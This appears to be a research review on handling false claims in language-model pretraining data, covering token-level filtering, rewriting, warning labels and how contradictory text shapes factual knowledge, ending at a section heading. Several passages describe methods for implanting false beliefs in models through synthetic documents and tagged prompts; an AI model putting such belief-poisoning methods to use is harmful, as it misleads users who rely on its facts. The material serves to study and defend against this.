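Dropping the whole page removes about 32 correct tokens for every false one. Deleting only the false span avoids that loss but can leave a gap in the argument, for example if the next sentence begins "This is why". Developers already edit pages this way for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes software that redacts unnecessary personal data from pretraining text.

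Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how poorly it predicted each token. A developer can keep the false span as context but leave its 30 tokens out of the loss, a technique called loss masking. The page stays readable, and the model still uses those tokens to predict the words that follow, but training does not directly teach it to produce them.

Apart from keeping the page, adding accurate pages is the only treatment that does not require anyone to locate the error. It suits false claims so widespread that a filter would miss many copies. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI for a different purpose, to change how the model acts. A developer could also attach a warning to the false sentence, though whether that changes what a model learns is a separate question.

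The advantage of editing over dropping grows when the detector makes mistakes. Suppose that all 67,000 flagged pages in the hypothetical collection have 1,000 tokens, and that 30 tokens on each mixed page are false. Dropping the flagged pages would remove 540,000 false tokens and about 66.5 million correct ones. If the detector located the false tokens exactly, deleting 30 tokens from each flagged page would remove the same false tokens but only 1.47 million correct ones, about 45 times fewer than dropping the pages.

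The labels narrow the developer's options. If a page asserts a false claim, the developer can correct, mask or delete the span. If the page rejects the claim, the developer should leave the text alone. Most contested or out-of-date claims need attribution or a date rather than deletion. When the checker returns "not enough information", keeping the page is usually safer, because a detector is likely to flag many sound pages.

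### An experiment on filtering tokens instead of pages

The main evidence for editing within pages comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They wanted to know whether filtering pretraining data could stop a model from acquiring a dangerous capability. They could not afford to train models large enough to have such capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to minimize the model's medical knowledge while preserving its knowledge of related subjects, especially biology.

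They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, and compared document filtering with two kinds of token filtering, loss masking and what they call removal. Removal masked the loss and also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never read the original token.

To filter tokens, Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token. They started with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They used one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and had Claude models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features, with a threshold of four standard deviations above the average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least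 one medical feature at any strength. This let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the full collection would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the labels the larger model would give. It combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, because the meaning of a word like "virus" can depend on the words after it as well as those before it. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, and a similar classifier for whole documents reached 0.941.

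The document classifier made the worse filter, even though it scored higher on its own task. The researchers trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed the models' ability to predict biology papers less than document filtering did.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because medical and other text often share a page. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so dropping them discarded about one useful token for every medical one. The classifier also missed a lot of medical text, since about 77% of all documents contained some. The problem is worse for documents that mix accurate AI safety content with false claims. In the 1,000-token example, 97% of the dropped text would be correct.

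The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with removal, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but did about as well as the unfiltered model on questions outside medicine and biology.

The filtered models still answered medical questions, and their answers were often fluent but wrong. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masked model listed "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". A developer who removes a false claim without replacing it with an accurate statement should expect something similar on a smaller scale, because the model may guess.

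Rathi and Radford also tested how easily the filtered models could regain the missing knowledge, by training them further on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with removal needed about four times as much text as the loss-masked model. The loss-masked model may have learned something about the medical tokens by reading them as context, a possibility the researchers had raised in advance. If so, masking a false sentence disrupts the page less than deleting it, but is also less thorough. In the invented page, a masked model would still learn to follow the false claim with "The matter is settled."

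Filtering was also about ten times less effective when the researchers waited until 40% of the way through training to start it. A developer who filters only the midtraining data should therefore expect a much smaller effect, at least if filtering false claims works like filtering medical knowledge.

The researchers also tested how well they could control the finished models by training them to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that token filtering leaves a clear boundary between words the model has trained on and words it has not. A false sentence about AI safety uses the same words as the true ones around it, so there is little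 reason to expect such a boundary there.

### Why weak labels can still be useful

No checker will label every claim correctly, so it matters how much labelling errors weaken a filter. Rathi and Radford measured this by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in ten raises that to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors mattered less once there were already many.

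They found three ways to work with poor labels. The simplest was to lower the classifier's threshold so that it caught almost all the medical text, along with a lot of other text. Large enough models could still learn the other subjects from what remained, although stricter filters reduced performance on every subject.

Labels could also be coarse. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. A token classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse than one trained on the detailed labels. This is encouraging for fact-checking, because a checker judges a claim or a sentence, not each word.

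The researchers trained a classifier on a tiny model with 13 million parameters, used it to label new text, and then trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier outperformed the smaller one at labelling tokens but did worse at labelling documents.

These results may not fully apply to false claims. Rathi and Radford filtered a subject area, which a classifier can usually recognise from the words on the page. The true and false versions of a sentence can share nearly all their words, so a classifier can't recognise a falsehood the same way. A stronger classifier trained on a weak fact-checker's labels might therefore learn to recognise the subjects on which the checker often finds errors, rather than the errors themselves.

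The low threshold is the hardest of the three remedies to transfer. It worked for medicine because the text to be preserved was plentiful and about other subjects. In a mixed document, the text most worth keeping is about the same subject as the error and is often in the next sentence. An aggressive filter for false claims about the experiment by Tice and colleagues would probably remove most of the true ones too, and a larger model could not make up for that loss if few other pages reported the result.

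Random label flips are also an easier test than a fact-checker's mistakes, which would probably cluster on new findings and unusual wording. The same true claim might then disappear from every page that contains it. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for misalignment, for example by removing stories about misbehaving AI, but much of that is again filtering by subject. The experiment shows that models respond to edits within a page and that such edits preserve more good text. The main remaining obstacle is labeling false claims accurately.

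### Rewriting instead of removing

Rewriting can keep a page complete, and developers already use it on a large scale. According to NVIDIA, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in its Nemotron-CC dataset are synthetic. Datology AI, a data curation company, warns that good synthetic pretraining text is hard to produce and can be extremely expensive, though it considers both problems solvable.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages to make them safe to train on. They chose this over deletion because deleting the pages would also have removed valuable information, such as the history of atrocities. The same reasoning applies to documents that mix accurate content with false claims. The researchers scored each page for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little harmful content as possible. Doing the same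 for false claims would flag more sound pages.

They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. They instructed it to add context before sensitive ideas, explain why those ideas were sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read in isolation. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens. A similar rule for mixed documents, requiring each sentence to be accurate in isolation, would help when a long page is split for training.

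The team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters using SafeWeb, filtering, examples of refusals, moral education texts and tags on harmful passages. The success rate of attempts to draw out harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Because the team combined these methods, the drop does not show how much the rewriting contributed.

Rewriting a passage to make it safer can remove its most specific facts. In one example published by Maini and colleagues, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite turns it into a conversation between a parent and a child, and the portion printed in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. A similar rewrite of a page about research might say that filtering "helped somewhat" and leave out the 31%.

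They also built their system to judge harm rather than truth, and the 31% figure is too recent to be in Llama 3.1 8B's training data. To correct the invented page, a developer would have to give the rewriter the right figure and its source. Fact-checking therefore has to come before rewriting.

In a newer approach, a language model controls the whole selection process. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a model that receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it. From the same pool of web pages, this yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. Models trained on the resulting text also predicted test text better, by up to 12.9% measured in bits per byte.

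A developer could add a sentence about accuracy to such a specification, which is much easier than collecting new training labels. But a model given only the page and the specification would still have to judge claims from memory.

To process the whole web with less compute, Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate the large one, and they agree with it on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. In a collection of a million pages, they would disagree with it on 54,000, more than twice the 20,000 mixed pages in the hypothetical example. The small models could therefore keep every page that the large model discarded for a false claim and still have a high agreement score. A developer would need to measure agreement separately on those pages.

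Rewriters can also add errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that without careful filtering of generated data, models readily learn the quirks of the model that produced it. Whether rewriting improves accuracy depends on how many pages are rewritten. Suppose a rewriter corrects every mixed page but introduces an error into some share of all the pages it rewrites. If it rewrote the whole hypothetical collection, it would add errors to more pages than it corrected once that share passed 2%, because only 2% of the pages had an error originally. If it rewrote only the 67,000 flagged pages, the limit would be 27%. Flagging pages first therefore makes rewriting much safer, even when most flagged pages have no error.

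Replacing only the false span is safer still, since ordinary software can confirm that the other 970 tokens have not changed. The replacement still needs a factual check. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software for post-training data that tests generated text for invented content and records why it rejected each sample. A developer who adapted such a check to corrections would have to supply the research paper as well as the original page, because the correct figure of 31% would look invented when compared with the page alone. If no reliable source is available for the replacement, the developer can still delete the 30 false tokens and keep the rest.

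## Whether warnings and source labels stop a model learning a falsehood

When a developer cannot correct a false sentence, or does not trust the tool that located it, a seemingly easy compromise is to keep the page and label it. The label can be a warning at the top or the name of the source, so that the model can learn which sources to rely on. Experiments on labels have had mixed results. Labels changed how much a model absorbed from the labelled statements when other training text had taught it what the labels meant. Plain English warnings had very little effect unless the claim was absurd.

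### Reading a warning and training on one

A warning about a false claim can appear in a model's prompt or in its training data. In a prompt, both the warning and the claim are available to the model when it answers. In training, each page slightly changes the model's parameters. When someone later asks about the subject, the answer depends on those parameters, and neither the page nor its warning is in the prompt.

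Models handle warnings and source labels imperfectly even when these appear in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen and Gemma models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. They sampled hundreds of responses per question and measured how far each hint moved the log-odds of the suggested answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing it. The table shows what their average shifts would do to an answer that a model would choose half the time without a hint.

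| Hint | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| The user's dog thinks the answer is X | At least 88% | At least 88% |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead the model thinks the answer is X | 61% | 61% |
| A professor thinks the answer is not X | 4% | 18% |

Denying the specific answer cancelled the hint, but describing the source as malicious only weakened it. Both models even moved towards answers from a predictor that the prompt described as right 0% of the time.

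*The SMeL Test* (2025) reports a similar weakness in larger models. GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one. When that source was Reddit, it still influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries, depending on the model and the other source. Newer models may do better.

A model may learn a falsehood from a text even if it can recognize a warning that the text is false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that opened with a notice saying they were false. Models easily picked out the notice when asked whether such documents were trustworthy. Yet training on the documents implanted the false claims about as well as it did without the notice, except for the most absurd claims.

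### What next-token training rewards

The reason lies in the quantity that training reduces. For a page made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

loss = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a sentence is true or whether the page endorses it.

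Suppose a page reads, "Warning: the next sentence is false. Filtering out discussion of AI cut the misalignment rate to 9%." The token "9%" adds 1.61 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, but only 0.22 if the model gives it 0.8. Training therefore raises the probability of the false figure despite the warning.

The warning gives the model a harmless way to predict this page better. The model could learn that pages with this warning give a figure of 9%, and leave its answers elsewhere unchanged. But it could also learn that filtering cut the rate to 9%, and repeat this everywhere. Either lesson lowers the loss on this page by the same amount, so training on this page alone doesn't favour the harmless one. Training on other pages can. If an unlabelled page gives the correct figure of 31%, a model that has learned to give 9% everywhere will predict that page badly.

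A warning after the false sentence helps even less, because the model predicts each token only from those before it and so cannot use the warning when predicting the false words.

### Labels that models learned to trust

Two experiments from 2023 tested what happens when other text does show which label to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues published the final version of one in 2024 as *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They further trained Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

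The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". In stage one, they trained the model on definitions linking aliases to people, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. If one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, for instance, the answers described "xyz" as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. Both tags were random six-character strings, so the model could learn which one was reliable only from this stage.

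In stage two, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to confirm or contradict them. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though every stage-two definition fitted the correct answers. The model had learned to learn more from definitions with that tag than from those with the other, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions.

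The model's loss was almost identical on the reliable and unreliable definitions, which had different tags. The two sets differed only in how much the model used them to answer questions, so a developer watching the training loss would not have noticed this difference.

The researchers also gave some stage-two definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. The unreliable tag made the model learn less on this test, but the reliable tag gave no advantage over an unfamiliar one, so it is unclear how much a good reputation helps. When the researchers trained on the data from both stages together, the reliable tag did better than the new one, as expected.

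Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the tags were right. The model ignored tags that were right only half the time, but when tags were right 95% of the time, it relied on them more than on the evidence. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. Labeling a generally accurate website as the source might therefore make a model more likely to absorb the site's occasional errors.

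When the tag came at the end of the definition, the effect disappeared when the researchers asked for names and was weaker on the other questions.

The researchers mainly explain the effect through gradients. A gradient is the direction in which one training example pushes the model's parameters. After stage one, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag aligned more closely with those of the matching questions, so learning such a definition also improved the answers. The researchers found some support for this account but did not establish why the gradients align. The effect also weakened as they processed more examples per training step, though the model then did worse on everything.

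In the other experiment, described in *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. The sources disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source attached, which matched one of the two sources. They then asked the model about the other 20.

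| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | How often the model followed TechNews on the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model thus learned to favor the more reliable source even when that source was wrong a quarter of the time. But the test measured only recall of the descriptions. When the researchers tried to make the model act as the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

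### Forty thousand documents for each falsehood

Slocum and colleagues worked with false claims and documents much closer to real web text. They used synthetic document finetuning, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from believable news (a golfer who turned down a rival league in 2022) to obvious nonsense (gravity that weakens with the cube of distance). For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with it, in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed each set with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a separate copy of the model on each mixture.

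The researchers judged belief by behaviour. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. On all but the most absurd claims, the models mostly acted as if the falsehood were true, and kept doing so in debate with another model. Belief fell only slightly when the researchers told the models after this training that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles.

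To test whether credibility mattered, the researchers rewrote the finished documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody recognisable. The models absorbed the claims about equally well from all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

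Consistency had a much larger effect. In another test, the researchers started with documents that contradicted the main story, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly made the models believe it much more, while making the documents more realistic had far less effect. A false claim that many pages repeat in the same clear form is therefore a bigger concern than one that appears once under a famous name.

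Belief usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens at about 500 tokens each. Repeating a smaller set of documents for the same amount of training instilled the plausible claims just as well, so developers who repeat their top-scoring pages could strengthen a plausible error without adding any new page that states it. These figures can't be used as a safe limit for pretraining, because the synthetic documents made up half the pages in this experiment, whereas five million tokens would be less than one in a million of the Olmo 3 pretraining tokens.

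Before training, the researchers measured how plausible the model found each claim, using the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims in later belief on most tests. The model needed more documents to believe absurd claims, and for these claims, repeating documents was a poorer substitute for using varied ones. For one absurd claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

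Warnings also lowered belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the rest. This was true both when every document opened with a line identifying it as synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false, and when a longer notice also summarised the story and identified the false parts. More eye-catching wording, which described each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

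The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning before implanting the false claims, but it believed the claims just as readily. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet it still learned from them.

One intervention did work. The researchers trained the model on example conversations that each included an instruction saying the claims were false and the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the trained model no longer acted on the claims. They suggest that the model learned to play a role and kept its ordinary answers separate. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced the model's belief in the claims but did not prevent it, so developers can't rely on this method for web pages.

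Labels can also make a learned falsehood harder to detect. Slocum and colleagues' standard method put a short tag at the start of each document and left the tag out of the loss. Models trained this way mentioned the false claim less often in unrelated conversations but still affirmed it about as strongly when asked. A developer who labelled false pages and then checked only for spontaneous mentions of the error might wrongly conclude that the label had worked.

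### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Label | Training text that showed which label to trust | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Random tag | Questions and answers that fitted one tag's definitions | Model absorbed more from the reliable tag |
| Berglund and colleagues | Name of an invented news source | Unattributed descriptions that mostly matched one source | Model recalled the reliable source's version |
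| Slocum and colleagues | Real, invented or no institutions | None | No clear difference |
| Slocum and colleagues | Warning in plain English | None | Lower belief in absurd claims only |

One explanation is that models respond to labels they have learned to use and largely ignore surface signs of prestige. The results in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) fit this explanation. Its models trained on pages with the web address at the top, and scrambling each address into a meaningless code worked just as well. The benefit therefore came from grouping pages by source rather than from recognising a respected name.

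A recent experiment shows that a modest number of training examples can change how a model reads a label. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe any statement placed inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each with the relevant fact in the tag, and mixed in some true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. Before training, the model acted on a new false fact, without citing the prompt, in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The experiment did not measure how much a model learns from tagged pages.

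*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models favour some real sources over others when they generate text. These preferences did not match how often a source's name appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in pretraining data, so a source's reputation in the training text does not seem to translate directly into trust.

The difference between finetuning and pretraining cannot explain the contrast in the table, because all three teams mainly finetuned existing models. It does limit how far any of the results apply to a pretraining filter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on a toy task with numbers, where the tags had a statistically clear but weak effect.

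The best evidence for labels in pretraining comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the text was junk, meaning biographies of so many people that each person appeared less than once on average. The junk cut the models' capacity to store the useful biographies by a factor of 20, compared with training on the useful text alone. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of two, even though the models weren't told what the token meant. But the junk was useless rather than false, and it never contradicted the useful text. The experiment therefore shows that a label can affect what a model stores, but it didn't test whether a label can stop a model learning a falsehood.

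Labels on real web text have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses needed 40% less text to reach the same benchmark performance, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores could help as much as addresses, but coarse ones had no effect. A "contains errors" flag would be about as coarse as a label can be. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make models trained on artificial data worse at some tasks, because the models become less able to infer the kind of text from a short passage. These studies measured general performance, not belief in false claims.

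Finetuning could also exaggerate how easily a model learns a falsehood, because it trains the model on so much text about one claim in a short time. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer synthetic documents, or adding more unrelated text, made the implanted subject less prominent in the model's internal activity. Those changes also affected how far the model treated the claim as true. The same false documents and their labels might therefore have a weaker effect when they are scattered through trillions of tokens.

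The most convincing explanation is that Slocum and colleagues used one-sided data. All 40,000 documents supported the false claim, and the web pages mixed in with them were unrelated, so ignoring the warnings did not make anything else in the new data harder for a model to predict. In both 2023 experiments, the training data included text that agreed with one label and contradicted the other, so a model that used the labels could predict that text better. When the labels no longer indicated what was true, the preference completely or almost completely disappeared.

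This also explains why learned tags worked and prestigious sources did not. A tag becomes useful only when a model sees true and false statements with different tags and can tell from other text which are which. In the credibility test, every document in a given training set had the same kind of source and made the same false claim, so the sources carried no information about accuracy. This explanation remains an inference because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the models, the length of the documents and the kind of claim. A cleaner test would add accurate, unlabelled documents on the same subjects to Slocum and colleagues' data and keep the warnings on the false ones. Training on true and false versions together can change what a model learns even without labels, so the test would need a control with the warnings removed.

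Real web data lies between these designs. A collection may contain many accurate pages that contradict an error about a well-covered subject, but only one research paper and a dozen careless summaries of a recent AI safety finding. A warning on one of those summaries would probably not stop a model learning a plausible false claim such as "filtering had the same effect", because little else in the data would support the warning.

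### Pages that quote a myth to correct it

If a model can learn a falsehood from a document with a notice at the top, it might also learn one from a rebuttal, such as the page that quotes the blogs' claim about filtering and corrects it to 31%. The risk may be lower, though, because Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the false claim for hundreds of words after the notice, while the rebuttal states it once, attributes it to somebody else and gives the correct figure. The rebuttal also conflicts with pages that repeat the myth, and the implanted claims took hold because they were presented consistently.

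Giving the correct figure probably does more to stop a model learning a false one than denying the false one does, so a rebuttal that omits the correct figure is riskier than one that includes it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small experiment without stage one, using "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model linked names to aliases better after "is" than after "is not", but "is" had no advantage on questions about other attributes, such as the country where the person lived. So a model may learn from "the rate was not 9%" mainly that the rate and 9% belong together.

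Some rebuttals explain a myth and the arguments for it at length, then refute it in a closing paragraph. If the developer splits such a page for training, one piece could contain the whole case for the myth and none of the refutation. The developer should keep the claim and its correction in the same piece, or leave the quoted myth out of the loss. Someone writing a new correction can avoid much of the problem by opening with the fact, as in "Filtering cut the rate to 31%, although some blogs give 9%," so that the right number follows the words "Filtering cut the rate to".

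When a page asserts a falsehood, the evidence favours changing the false sentence over attaching a warning. Even if a model learns to heed a warning on a whole page, the warning would also reduce what it learns from the page's accurate sentences. A better label would be a short, fixed tag placed directly before each false sentence, across many subjects on which the collection also contains accurate, untagged text. But a checker would have to find every false sentence first, and the developer could then delete or correct those sentences instead.

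## Effects on factual knowledge

If a developer leaves a false sentence in the pretraining text, the model trains on both the true and false versions of the claim. It may then give either version consistently or switch between them. If the developer removes the whole page instead, the model's loss of factual knowledge depends on how many accurate pages about the subject remain.

### Scattered slips and one repeated error

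Mathematics is convenient for studying contradictory text because a program can generate the problems and check every answer. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

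The obvious test is to check whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. This can mislead. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct and that the wrong half can take ten forms. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have generated:

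share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Share with random slips | Share with one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The top row comes from problems in the training text, and the other rows come from a larger dataset and new problems. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters scored below 50% on random slips, partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training.

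The models therefore modestly favoured the correct solution over random errors, but did not favour it over a consistent false rule. The experiment was based on the idea that learning to predict text amounts to learning to compress it. One correct rule accounts for thousands of correct answers, whereas a model has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule is as compact as the true one, so compression does not favour either.

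Krestnikov's further tests did not support the full version of this idea. If compactness were what mattered, the correct share should rise as the false rule requires memorising more constants. In the largest of the original models, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3% as the number of constants rose from 1 to 64. Krestnikov now treats compression as an interpretation, not as something the experiments measured. The one-constant case is also an exception to the main result, because a single consistent false rule did worse than the truth there, and the paper does not explain why.

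Predictability fits the results better. In another experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. When one visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the models could learn the pattern, and the correct share fell to 43–45%. When the choice depended on a calculation that the models never learned, the correct share stayed at 53–56%. The models still gave the correct answer about twice the probability of the wrong answer used in training, so they had not switched to the false system and may only have become less sure of the correct answer.

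Frequency also affected the two kinds of error differently. When the text contained four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% its frequency would predict. With errors that all followed one false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when false solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

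This suggests that a repeated myth on AI safety pages is more dangerous than a random slip. If someone types 13% instead of 31%, few others will make the same error. But a myth such as "filtering had the same effect" can spread unchanged from page to page, and writers can draw conclusions from it that agree with each other. This is an inference from mathematics, where a model can work out the correct answer from a rule, whereas it has even less to help it choose a figure like 31%, which doesn't follow from any rule.

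A model is less likely to learn false claims that disagree with one another, which helps users but complicates measurement. If ten pages give the correct figure of 31% and ten others each give a different wrong figure, 31% is the most common answer, and a model that gives its most likely answer will probably get it right. If the other ten pages all give 9%, the two figures are tied. In Krestnikov's experiment, 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a false rule. A developer with a limited fact-checking budget should therefore start with errors that many pages repeat.

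Myths also tend to sound true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths. A model does badly on this test if it judges statements by whether they sound true rather than whether they are true. Models switched between these two ways of judging during pretraining, so more training did not steadily improve their ability to tell misconceptions from surprising truths.

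### What happens to facts the model already knows

Models are often trained on a false claim after they have learned the true one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this by continuing the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on statements about 52 well-established facts. The statements ranged in style from forum posts to academic prose, and some were false, such as the claim that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

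| False share of the training statements | False share of the answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

(The paper's abstract says that 50–100% false text changed over 55% of responses, but that applies only to the top of the range.)

The share of ambiguous answers stayed between 25% and 35% at most levels, so false answers mainly replaced correct ones. In each row, the share of false answers was lower than the share of false statements in the training data, presumably because the models had already learned the facts. If so, a few false pages among many accurate ones would do limited damage. The risk is greater for a recent finding covered by one accurate paper and a dozen wrong summaries, because 92% of the pages are false and the model has not already learned the finding.

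The experiment exaggerates the effect in one respect, because the training text contained only statements about the chosen facts. The models' answers tended to change suddenly after long stable periods. When all the text was false, the answers visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, though its stated batch size would allow up to a million.

General tests could easily have missed the damage. In six of eight comparisons, scores stayed about the same on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, and on a test of harmless and helpful responses. Scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell sharply, but a developer could not have told from the drop which facts had changed.

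Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, ran a harsher test in which the model saw only the false versions. They changed the answer to each of 2,000 real facts (making Paris the capital of Germany, for instance) and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the altered facts. Before this training, the model knew 30% of the real facts. Afterwards, it responded to questions about those facts as follows.

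| Answers given | Share of previously known facts |
|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 12.2% |
| Both the correct and the false one | 37.2% |
| Only the false one | 29.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% |

The false answer appeared for about 66% of the facts the model had already learned and 56% of those it had not. Having learned the correct answer did not prevent the model from learning the false one, although it often retained the correct answer too. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since the previously learned facts probably concern more familiar subjects. The training method was also unusual, because the model first memorised pairs of names joined by a meaningless token and only later learned what the token meant.

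When a model retains two conflicting versions of a fact, its answer to a single question may reveal only one. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the conflict in the model's internal layers. They trained GPT-2 XL further on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. They trained a second copy without the contradictions, then estimated each copy's confidence in its next word at successive layers. Confidence rose at the same rate in both copies until layer 40 of 48. After that, it fell in the copy trained on contradictory biographies and kept rising in the other. Three other models showed the same pattern.

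The researchers also tried to switch the conflicted model's answer by copying activity into it from the clean model. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the output of the best single layer switched the answer for 62% of the invented conflicts but only 43% of conflicts based on real-world facts. The other three models also had a lower success rate on real-world conflicts, so developers should not count on repairing such conflicts after training.

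### Correct answers and wrong decisions

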